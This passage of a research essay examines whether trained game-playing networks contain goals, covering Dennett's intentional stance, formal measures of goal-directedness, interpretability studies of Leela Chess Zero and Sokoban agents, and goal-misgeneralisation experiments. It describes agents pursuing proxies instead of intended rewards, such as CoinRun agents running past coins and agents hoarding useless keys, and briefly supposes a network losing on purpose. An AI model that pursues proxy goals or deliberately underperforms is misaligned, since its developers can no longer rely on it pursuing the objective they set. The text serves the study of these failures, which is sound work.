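If the game changes, an agent with only reflexes should respond to familiar features as it did before, whether or not this still helps. Where those features are missing or misleading, it should play badly, as strong Go programs do against opponents trained to exploit them. If shard theory is right, the agent may instead find new ways to reach an outcome, but only where something in the situation activates the right drive, and a superficial change might lead it to pursue a different outcome.

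The strongest evidence against both versions of this view would be a chess agent that kept finding new ways to give checkmate when checkmate earned no reward, however the experimenters changed the pieces and the board.

On this view, training on a new game should weaken the old responses that the new game penalises. Others may survive because the new game rarely triggers them, so surviving habits wouldn't refute the view. To refute it, researchers would need to show that an old aim still guided the agent in positions that neither game had covered, or that the aim reappeared through new methods after training had removed the original ones.

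If training scores each game separately, the view predicts that the agent will not care what happens after the final move, because training never made a move more likely for its effect on a later game. It would be very hard to explain, on this view, why an agent deliberately lost a game it was winning to gain an advantage in future ones if training had never rewarded such a sacrifice.

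## The view that a goal is a way of describing behaviour

On the third view, an agent has a goal if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has one. Nothing inside the network has to correspond to the goal, whereas on the first two views a goal is something that a trained network either contains or lacks.

### Dennett's chess-playing computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways that someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. In the physical stance, the player traces the physical processes in the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. In the design stance, the player follows the program's instructions, assuming the machine works as designed. In the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer has certain information and certain goals, such as checkmate and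 winning pieces, and then works out the most rational move.

Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so a human opponent's best hope of winning was to take the intentional stance. AlphaZero's opponents face the same problem. Nobody can work out its next move by inspecting its weights, but a good player can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing.

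Dennett claimed only that treating the computer as if it had beliefs and desires gives good predictions, not that it really has them or is conscious. Choosing a stance is a practical decision, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine and the physical stance when repairing it. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that people can predict in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

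On this view, good predictions of behaviour reveal little about the mechanism behind it. Dennett says that successfully predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it can't confirm any particular account of its design, because the prediction doesn't rely on one. So an observer who correctly predicts a thousand moves by assuming that a chess network wants to win has not shown that the network contains a learned objective.

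This view need not attribute goals to everything, because describing something as having a goal doesn't always help predict its behaviour. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, imagines someone who says that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description adds nothing, because everyone already knew that the lectern wouldn't move. In chess, by contrast, the intentional stance typically narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

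Dennett also holds that observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact, so goals are not just a matter of opinion. When two descriptions predict about equally well, he thinks there may be no further fact about which is right. "It wants to win" and "it wants to trap the enemy king" might be such a pair for a chess network that has only ever played ordinary chess.

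### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It uses "agent" more narrowly than usual, for a system that an observer describes by what it optimises, and "device" for one that an observer describes by a rule from inputs to outputs. Any system can be described either way, and the calculation shows which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

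A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal description "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without tree search, is a clearer case. The goal description "it wants to win at the game of go" is far shorter than a mechanical description, which would consist mostly of a huge list of weights.

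For the calculation, let *x* be the inputs that the system received and *y* the actions it took. The observer lists the possible devices *d* and the possible goals *u*, and gives each a prior weight *w*. Each list yields a mixture, which is a weighted average of the probabilities that its members assign to the actions:

*M*_device(*y*|*x*) = Σ_d *w*_d · *d*(*y*|*x*)

*M*_agent(*y*|*x*) = Σ_u *w*_u · π_u(*y*|*x*)

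Here π_u(*y*|*x*) is the probability that a system pursuing goal *u*, with some mistakes, would take those actions. If the observer starts out undecided between the two kinds of description, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent|*x*, *y*) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices responded only to what was directly in front of them and to their own last move.

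Suppose, as an invented example, that the object climbs a staircase-shaped corridor of 24 steps to a balloon at the top, without a wrong step. A system whose goal is this balloon, and which takes a wrong step with probability ε each time, would follow this path with probability (1 − ε)²⁴. Averaged over all values of ε, this probability is 1/25. The balloon is one of four possible goals, so the agent mixture gives the path a probability of about 1/100.

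On these stairs a device meets only four combinations of view and last move, six times each. The observer has to learn the device's response to each combination separately. The formula that Orseau and colleagues use gives the six responses to each combination a probability of 1/84, and the whole path a probability of (1/84)⁴, or about one in 50 million. The goal is therefore the better description by about 500,000 to 1, even though a device with four fixed responses would climb the stairs just as well.

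Orseau and colleagues report the negative log-likelihood, −ln *M*, for their own paths. It is lower when a description predicts the path better. An object that ran in circles for 25 steps scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent. One that went straight to the magenta balloon scored 18.2 as a device and 11.3 as an agent, so the odds that it was an agent were over 900 to 1.

Another object headed for one balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to a different one. It scored 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a fixed goal, but only 30.3 as an agent that could change its goal. Whether it counted as an agent therefore depended on which kinds of agent the observer included. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

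### Scoring a misgeneralising path

Langosco and colleagues used the two mixtures to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in a new environment but the agent mixture gives its paths a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does.

They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal. They generated paths by rule instead of training a network. The misgeneralising path took the shortest route to the square where the goal used to be. The path for the capability failure imitated an agent that had memorised a single route. It started from an unfamiliar square and moved at random for 50 steps unless it reached the memorised route, which it then followed to the end.

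| Path | −ln *M*_agent | −ln *M*_device | Reported probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The probabilities follow from the two scores. Dividing the top and bottom of Bayes' rule by *M*_agent gives

*P*(agent) = 1/(1 + e^(*A* − *D*))

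where *A* is the score as an agent and *D* the score as a device. For the misgeneralising path, *A* − *D* is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9. Since e^(−15.9) is about 0.00000012, the probability is almost exactly 1, and the odds are about 8 million to 1. For the capability failure, *A* − *D* is 72 − 69 = 3. Since e³ is about 20.1, the probability is 1/21.1, or 0.047. The reported 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, and the rounding of 72 and 69 to whole numbers could explain the discrepancy. Both scores are poor because nothing predicts random movement well, and the device description is only slightly better.

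The test shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not what is inside a misgeneralising network. A network that stored a direction for every square, each leading to the old goal, would produce the same paths and get the same 0.9999. Someone who expects only local behaviour could therefore accept that goal misgeneralisation, defined this way, is common.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible prior weights for the possible goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments. They also say that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into the scheme, which seriously limits its use for self-play.

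### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. They begin with a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a score, and work out how agents of every level of competence at maximising *U* would act if their behaviour were otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, such an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected *U*). With β = 0 it acts at random, and with a very large β it nearly always takes the best action. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β predicts the real agent best:

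MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( ln π_β(*a*_t|*s*_t) − ln(1/*n*_t) ) ]

Here π is the real policy, π_β the predicted one, *a*_t the action taken in situation *s*_t, and *n*_t the number of actions available. E_π is an average over the situations and actions that the agent's behaviour produces.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which makes the predicted probability of moving towards the cheese 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

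A mouse that always ran away from its supposed goal would also count as goal-directed, because β can be negative. By this measure, a chess network that learned to lose on purpose could be as goal-directed with respect to winning as a champion. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative when performance is worse than random would fix this.

MEG measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does, whereas the mixtures compare the goal with a device. A mouse with a single reflex, "turn towards the smell", gets the same MEG score of 0.69 as a mouse that plans its route. A high MEG is therefore evidence against random behaviour, but it can't by itself distinguish a learned objective from local behaviour.

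If the observer doesn't know the goal, an algorithm can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this with policies that were optimal for crossing a small grid to a goal area beside a cliff. As they widened the area from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell, because a larger area is easier to reach by accident. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one the reward specified described its behaviour better.

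They also prove that if an agent's actions can affect some final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. So in a game where gathering resources was the only way to influence who won, an agent that wanted resources only as a means to winning would score at least as high for resources as for winning.

A measure of goal-directedness depends on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. Every policy that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the highest possible score if its own actions are treated as the goal, just as a lectern can be described as wanting to stay where it is. An observer who overlooks the outcome an agent pursues may get a misleadingly low score.

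MEG also covers only the situations that the agent's own behaviour leads to, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from ones that merely coincided with them, and that studying the network's internal algorithm could have advantages over studying behaviour alone.

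### A second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective, partly because observers can always specify a goal more finely. A tennis player might want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time, and many matches would fit all three. Further evidence can settle some of these cases. In Gwern's example, Go programs gave up territory to make a win safer, so they were evidently not playing for the largest margin. But evidence can't settle every case, because an observer can always draw another distinction.

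Their other main argument matters more for self-play. The causal model behind MEG has one decision-maker, in surroundings that don't make decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse that competes for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, neither the other mouse nor an observer scoring the first mouse's goal-directedness can tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

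Game theory offers ways to solve such problems, but they require assumptions about how the players reason, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by freezing the opponent's weights, as some self-play training does. A frozen opponent is part of the environment, so the single-agent measure applies again. But the score then describes the agent only against that opponent, and it might behave differently against another.

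Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it. The experiment is weak evidence about game-playing agents, because a network that only sorts points into two groups does not need to represent a goal. The classifiers also used only the networks' weights, not their activations.

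Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that "goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents". A mouse that knows nothing about cheese might look for something yellow, and it would then be searching for cheese partly because of what its surroundings contain. They propose studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations with many interacting agents. Researchers would vary the constraints and observe, for example, how persistent the agents are, without first deciding which goals to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such simulations may not resemble real use, and that real use will change.

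Simulation would help with the second mouse, since the agents would respond to one another as they do in a real game. But to report that an agent persisted, a researcher would still have to describe what it persisted in, which raises the problem of the tennis player again. Dennett's position seems more defensible than the claim that nothing here is objective, because observers choose which goals to consider, but their choice doesn't affect how well each goal predicts behaviour.

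### Two players that have always made the same moves

One objection to this approach is that two agents can behave alike in every game so far and differ in the next one. Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives an example with tic-tac-toe. One player reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up its move in a table. Both play perfectly and make the same moves. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first player still plays perfectly, but the second loses to any sensible opponent.

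The important difference between the two players existed before the rules changed, yet if a goal were only a summary of past behaviour, they would have had the same goal until then.

The reply, according to the essay, is that people who say an agent is pursuing a goal mean to predict what it will do in new circumstances as well as summarise what it has done. On this reading, the two players had different goals all along, but the observer lacked the evidence to tell them apart. A goal persists across situations if the same description still predicts the agent's behaviour after the game changes. It persists past the end of the game if a description that includes later games predicts that behaviour better than one that stops at the final move. Ordinary training games can't separate those two descriptions when both predict that the agent will try to win the current game, and many different rewards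 fit the same play.

Even changing the game may not reveal how two players differ. Suppose a third tic-tac-toe player wants three in a row whatever the rules. When the rules are reversed, it loses, just like the player with the table. The two would behave differently on a larger board, because the table has no entries for it, while the third player would find new ways to make a line.

The drawback of this reply is that, until someone plays the changed game, past moves give no reason to expect one player's behaviour over the other's. To predict this, an observer needs information about how the players work or how they came about, which a pure description of behaviour doesn't include.

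Dennett's 1981 essay offers a partial answer. A simple thermostat connected to different equipment would control the water level in a tank just as well as it controls temperature, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what its internal states represent. If an engineer gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, far fewer internal arrangements could produce its behaviour, and it would also detect and respond to changes in its surroundings. The more varied an agent's successful behaviour, the more evidence it provides about the agent's internal states.

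For chess, this argument rules out a giant table of moves but not a large set of overlapping rules of thumb.

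## Do trained game players contain anything that works as a goal?

Some researchers have looked inside trained networks to tell an objective from a large set of rules of thumb. One tool is the probe, a small model trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the information affects any move. Researchers test for an effect by intervening, which means changing the activity while the network is running and seeing whether the agent behaves differently.

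Such experiments can reveal knowledge, planning or a goal. A network has knowledge if its activity carries information about the game, such as who holds a flag. It plans if it works out later moves and uses them to choose its current one. It has a goal only if it also contains a learned objective, meaning a ranking of outcomes that steers its choices. A network could carry complete information about the board without planning, or plan a route without containing anything that ranks the possible destinations.

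### Capture the Flag and its two training loops

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents on a version of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams try to take the flag from each other's base and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A match lasts 4,500 steps and has a single result, and an agent rewarded only for that result learned nothing.

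The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward, which is a table with one number for each of 13 events, such as capturing the flag or getting tagged by an opponent. In the inner loop, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase

Σ_t γ^t *w*(ρ_t)

where ρ_t is the event at step *t*, *w*(ρ_t) is the table's number for it, and γ is a discount of 0.99 per step.

The outer loop adjusted the table while thirty agents trained side by side. It regularly estimated each agent's chance of beating another. If that chance was too low, the agent copied the other's policy and table, so tables that led to wins spread. The program sometimes raised or lowered the copied numbers by 20 per cent. The researchers chose which events started with positive numbers and which with negative ones, but the outer loop set their later sizes. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag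 was large early in training and smaller later, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled. As that penalty grew, the agents defended their own base more.

The outer loop selects agents for winning, and the table rewards things that usually help them win, much as evolution selected for offspring and gave people appetites. Because the outer loop compares agents over many matches, it could also create an incentive that extends from one match to the next. But the table is part of the training program, and calling it an "internal reward" doesn't make it an objective inside the policy.

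The policy nevertheless receives the reward during play, which AlphaZero's network does not. Its inputs at every step include the screen image, its own last action and the reward from the step before. It gets only the reward number, not the table or a direct report of the 13 events. Different events usually have different numbers, so the policy could use the reward to infer, for example, that opponents out of sight have just captured a flag. It could also have learned to pursue the number itself.

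A false signal could help show whether an agent pursues the number itself or only uses it as information about the match. Suppose an experimenter gave a trained agent a high number whenever it stood in one particular corner. Its weights would be fixed, but it could use its memory to learn the pattern. If it kept returning to the corner while its team lost, it would be pursuing the number. An agent that used the number only as information might misjudge how the match was going, but it would have no reason to stay in the corner.

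Jaderberg and colleagues used probes to test whether the agents' memory contained the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each question about five points in time, from the recent past to the near future. They scored each probe by how often it rated a random "yes" moment above a random "no" moment, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for an agent trained by plain self-play with hand-set rewards. One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate was carrying the flag.

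These results show that the agent has knowledge. It also has a critic, which ranks situations by predicting the agent's future internal reward. But the policy and the critic are separate outputs computed from the same internal state, and the critic's estimate plays no part in choosing an action, so deleting the critic after training would not change how the agent plays. The situations a critic rates highly may not even be the ones the policy steers toward, as Langosco and colleagues found with CoinRun.

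### Look-ahead in a chess network

There is better evidence of planning in chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, without its tree search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network alone still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It had learned to imitate the search results of an earlier version, so reward for winning shaped it only indirectly.

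The network stores a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine each square's numbers separately. Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both sides. If the network looks ahead, the numbers it stores for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

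Their first line of evidence comes from copying activity between two boards. They altered each puzzle slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that Leela preferred a different move. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced its activity for one square, in one layer, with that from the altered board. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That would lower a move's probability from 50 per cent to 1/(1 + e^1.88), or 13 per cent. Excluding that square and the squares of the first move and the alteration, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

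The second concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from one square to another. One of the network's 360 heads often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Blocking this connection reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to cut a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18. Blocking all 4,095 other connections in the same head had much less effect. Other heads carry information along the moves of a particular type of piece, such as a knight or rook. Stopping the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. This suggests the network uses these heads to compute the effects of moving the piece there.

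The third is a probe that reads the best move two turns ahead. Given the first move, it identified the third move's destination square with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so the probe can't have been solving the puzzles itself. The 92 per cent figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solved and that have one best line.

Together, these experiments show that information about a later move helps determine the current one, which is at least part of planning. But Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play, and they chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely. In 83 per cent of their puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

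Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. The head that carries information back from the third move mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square, and much less when all three moves landed on different squares. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head was more active in longer lines without checkmate. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to consist of several mechanisms, each suited to certain positions, which fits the local view fairly well. However, the main head responded to the same patterns of squares whether they came early or late in a line, which suggests something more general than a store of memorised tactics.

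Cruz found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though the probe was much less accurate there. He also examined 609 positions in which Leela favored two first moves about equally. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. So the network processes both lines, and later moves in each affect its choice. Cruz says he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

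None of this identifies a goal. The probe decodes moves, and the interventions disrupt information that Leela needs to find the best move. A network with checkmate as its goal would need this information, but so would one that had only learned to reproduce the first moves of successful lines. The head that responds to checkmates could be part of an objective, or it could just respond to a familiar kind of attack.

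### A plan laid out on the board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Three studies examined a type of agent whose memory forms a grid matching the board. The main version runs through its three layers three times before every move. The designers gave the agent no model of the game and no search algorithm. Unlike Leela, it learned directly from reward: +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for each step.

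In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) counted an agent as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions gave a map of the agent's intended route. The map often changed before the agent moved, for example from a short route that turned out to be blocked to a longer one that worked. The maps also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

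To test whether the agent followed these maps, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then altered the network's activity so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they made this change in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of the same size had these effects in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of trials, respectively.

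In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested harder levels, where a probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action accordingly in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when a case counted as a success if any one of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually worked out a better one and followed it. Something other than the stored plan must therefore have survived the edit and guided the agent.

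A second paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how the network builds the plan. The researchers found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store planned paths. Each channel is a grid with one number per square. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel has high values on the first two squares of the path and a "right" channel has high values on the next two. The agent solved 57.6 per cent fewer levels when the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, and 10.5 per cent fewer when they did the same to the other 37.

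The network starts paths at both the boxes and the targets. Small sets of weights, called kernels, then extend each path about a square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, until the two ends meet. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path normally turns only when it can't continue straight. At a wall the network produces negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last steps, so another route can develop. If two routes form for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only one route is left. In one test the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a path straight through it.

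This is convincing evidence of planning, but it is harder to judge whether it is also evidence of a goal. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number that represented how good each plan was and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by comparing the values of several plans. A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the path channels act as a value function, because routes with higher activity win out over others and obstacles reduce that activity. They therefore call the agent a mesa-optimiser and say it settles whether such agents exist.

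They also found that this learned value differs from the training reward. Each step reduces the training reward by 0.1, so a long path should score lower than a short one, but the channels don't record a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because it connects first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer one.

The network contains a standard of success in the sense that it chooses between partial plans, and a path scores well if it leads to a target without hitting anything. But the edits that worked best changed the agent's route rather than the outcome it was trying to reach. In the 2024 study, researchers also edited the network using a probe for which target the agent would fill next, and this changed actions as intended in only 4.6 per cent of cases. The preference for targets seems to lie mostly in the weights that start paths at target squares.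 An experimenter could test this by changing those weights to start paths at some other kind of square. If the agent then delivered boxes there by routes it had never used, that would be much stronger evidence of an objective.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied comes closer to this test, because changing one number in its cheese-tracking channels can send the agent to a new place. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, they targeted each square and scored, from 0 to 1, how probable the direct steps towards it became. The average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. It was harder to steer the agent to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

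An edit like this may change the agent's information rather than its goal. Someone who hears that the shop has moved will walk to a different street, but still wants groceries. The channels might only record where the cheese is, while another part of the network makes the agent go there. Changing the channels would redirect the agent whether they hold its goal or just the cheese's location.

Another of their experiments supports the first explanation. They measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent was choosing its route. The agent became much less likely to head for the cheese. In many cases, the effect was the same as if the network hadn't detected any cheese at all. If the difference measured the strength of a desire, one would expect adding it a second time to make the agent more likely to head for the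 cheese, but it didn't. By contrast, adding a similar edit for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

A follow-up, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, describes an agent trained to reach a gem in a game where many levels first required it to fetch up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. When the experimenters removed the locks and put each object in a different arm of a cross-shaped maze, the agent still went for the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials, although it could have walked straight to the gem. It had evidently not learned to fetch keys only when it needed them.

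Raising every activation in one layer by 4.8 made the agent go for the green key first in 94 per cent of trials. Lowering them by 5.8 sent the agent to the red key in 52 per cent. The agent could still find its way, and the objects hadn't moved, so this looks more like a change of aim than the edit to the cheese channels does. It probably works because activity in this layer rises as the agent collects things, so raising it imitates a later stage of the game. But this doesn't explain the red key, and it was hard to predict which amount would lead to which object.

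A different edit had more predictable effects. The network marks the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit with strongly negative values. When the experimenters set these values to zero in three of the four arms, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. The values therefore represent destinations and steer the agent, and the network also produces zeros in normal play. However, when the experimenters shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the same arms regardless of what was in them, so the edit controls where the agent goes but not which object it pursues.

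### What would count as finding an objective

These cases suggest that researchers have found an objective if they can identify a representation of outcomes that steers the agent's choices, and if editing that representation changes what the agent pursues in a way they can predict.

The representation has to be of outcomes because every capable player carries information about the present, and a planner also carries information about its next moves. So the flag-carrying neuron and Leela's stored third move are not enough. The representation has to steer choices because a network can rank outcomes without using the ranking to choose, as the Capture the Flag critic does. The edit also has to leave the agent's information and skills unchanged. Otherwise, giving an agent a false belief about the cheese would count as giving it a new goal.

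Predictability matters because almost any large change to a network will alter the agent's behaviour. If researchers try a hundred edits and report the one that sent the agent to the red key, they have learned little about its goals. They should predict beforehand what the edited agent will do in several unfamiliar situations, including some where the new outcome requires actions that were useless for reaching the old one. An agent with only local behaviour would be unlikely to find those actions.

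In chess, the test might start from a pattern of activity that represents checkmate of the enemy king. Researchers would reverse the pattern's effect and test the network on varied positions. If the network had an objective, it should now skilfully avoid giving checkmate, declining mates it would normally play while still protecting its pieces. If it avoided checkmate only when attacking with a rook, the researchers would have found something more like one of shard theory's drives. If it just began to play badly, they would have damaged its ability to play and learned nothing about its goal.

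This test gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition for an objective, so a network could fail it and still have one. The relevant information could be spread over so many parts that no simple edit isolates it, or it could be fixed in the weights, as the preference for targets seems to be in Sokoban. Someone who regards goals as descriptions of behaviour would add that an agent can reliably pursue an outcome without any separate part that represents it.

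The results from Sokoban and the mazes, where the agents had no opponents, come closest to meeting it. Leela and the Capture the Flag agents developed their skill through competition, but so far researchers have found only look-ahead and knowledge in them. This difference may be due more to the methods than to competition, because a destination in a maze is a single square that researchers can identify, whereas a won game of chess can end in a huge number of different positions.

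## What agents pursue when the game is changed, and why this matters for goal misgeneralisation

Another way to look for a goal is to change the game, without altering the network, and watch what the agent does. The standard examples of goal misgeneralisation come from experiments of this kind by Langosco and colleagues. They used only single-player games, so their results concern the goals an agent can acquire from reward, not the effects of competition.

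The games came from Procgen, a suite in which a program generates the levels. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so memorising a few of them would not have helped. It saw only the pixels currently on the screen and had no memory of earlier frames. In most experiments, the researchers then tested it on levels with a change it had never seen in training.

### Moving the coin

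In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for getting the coin, which ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

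In training, running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever aim is easier, either because it depends on simpler features or because it gives more frequent signs of progress. An agent can move right at every step, but it reaches a coin only once per level.

The CoinRun agent may not have ignored the coin completely, because it hit the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see it would by accident. But when *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with a different network, the agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

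The researchers also trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the levels made the agents far more likely to go for it in the test. An agent that ignored every randomly placed coin would have lost at most 0.2 points out of 10 per level on average, so a small difference in reward changed how the trained agents behaved.

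In the repeat experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level, even though they had never seen one in the first four-fifths. This time, the aim that persisted across situations was the intended one. It may have been fairly simple, since a habit of moving towards anything that looks like a coin would produce the same result.

### Cheese, colours and keys

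The second game was a maze with cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers later moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. To their surprise, these agents still relied on the corner unless the region was quite large. So an agent can keep pursuing a proxy goal even when training gives some reward for abandoning it.

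The maze agent is a better candidate for having learned an objective than the CoinRun agent. The CoinRun agent can run right using much the same movements in every level, but the maze agent has to take different turns to reach the corner of each unfamiliar maze, and some of those turns lead away from the corner.

In another version of the maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem. This counts as misgeneralisation if the developers wanted the agent to fetch lines, but not if they wanted it to fetch yellow things, even though the agent is the same in both cases.

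In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

The agent gathered keys, which had been a means to reward, even when they no longer helped. This is a small example of what people who expect agents to develop lasting aims predict about resources. But sometimes the agent noticed the keys it already held, displayed in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests stayed shut. An agent that valued keys as a resource would have no reason to do this. The behaviour looks more like an attraction to anything shaped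 like a key, which fits shard theory's idea of a drive at least as well as it fits a general aim of gathering resources.

### One agent, two proxies

The researchers also ran the CoinRun agent's critic, which predicts future reward, on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

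They then made the wall at the end permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An agent that followed its critic would have stopped at the wall or come back, because the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was touching the wall and had not yet passed it.

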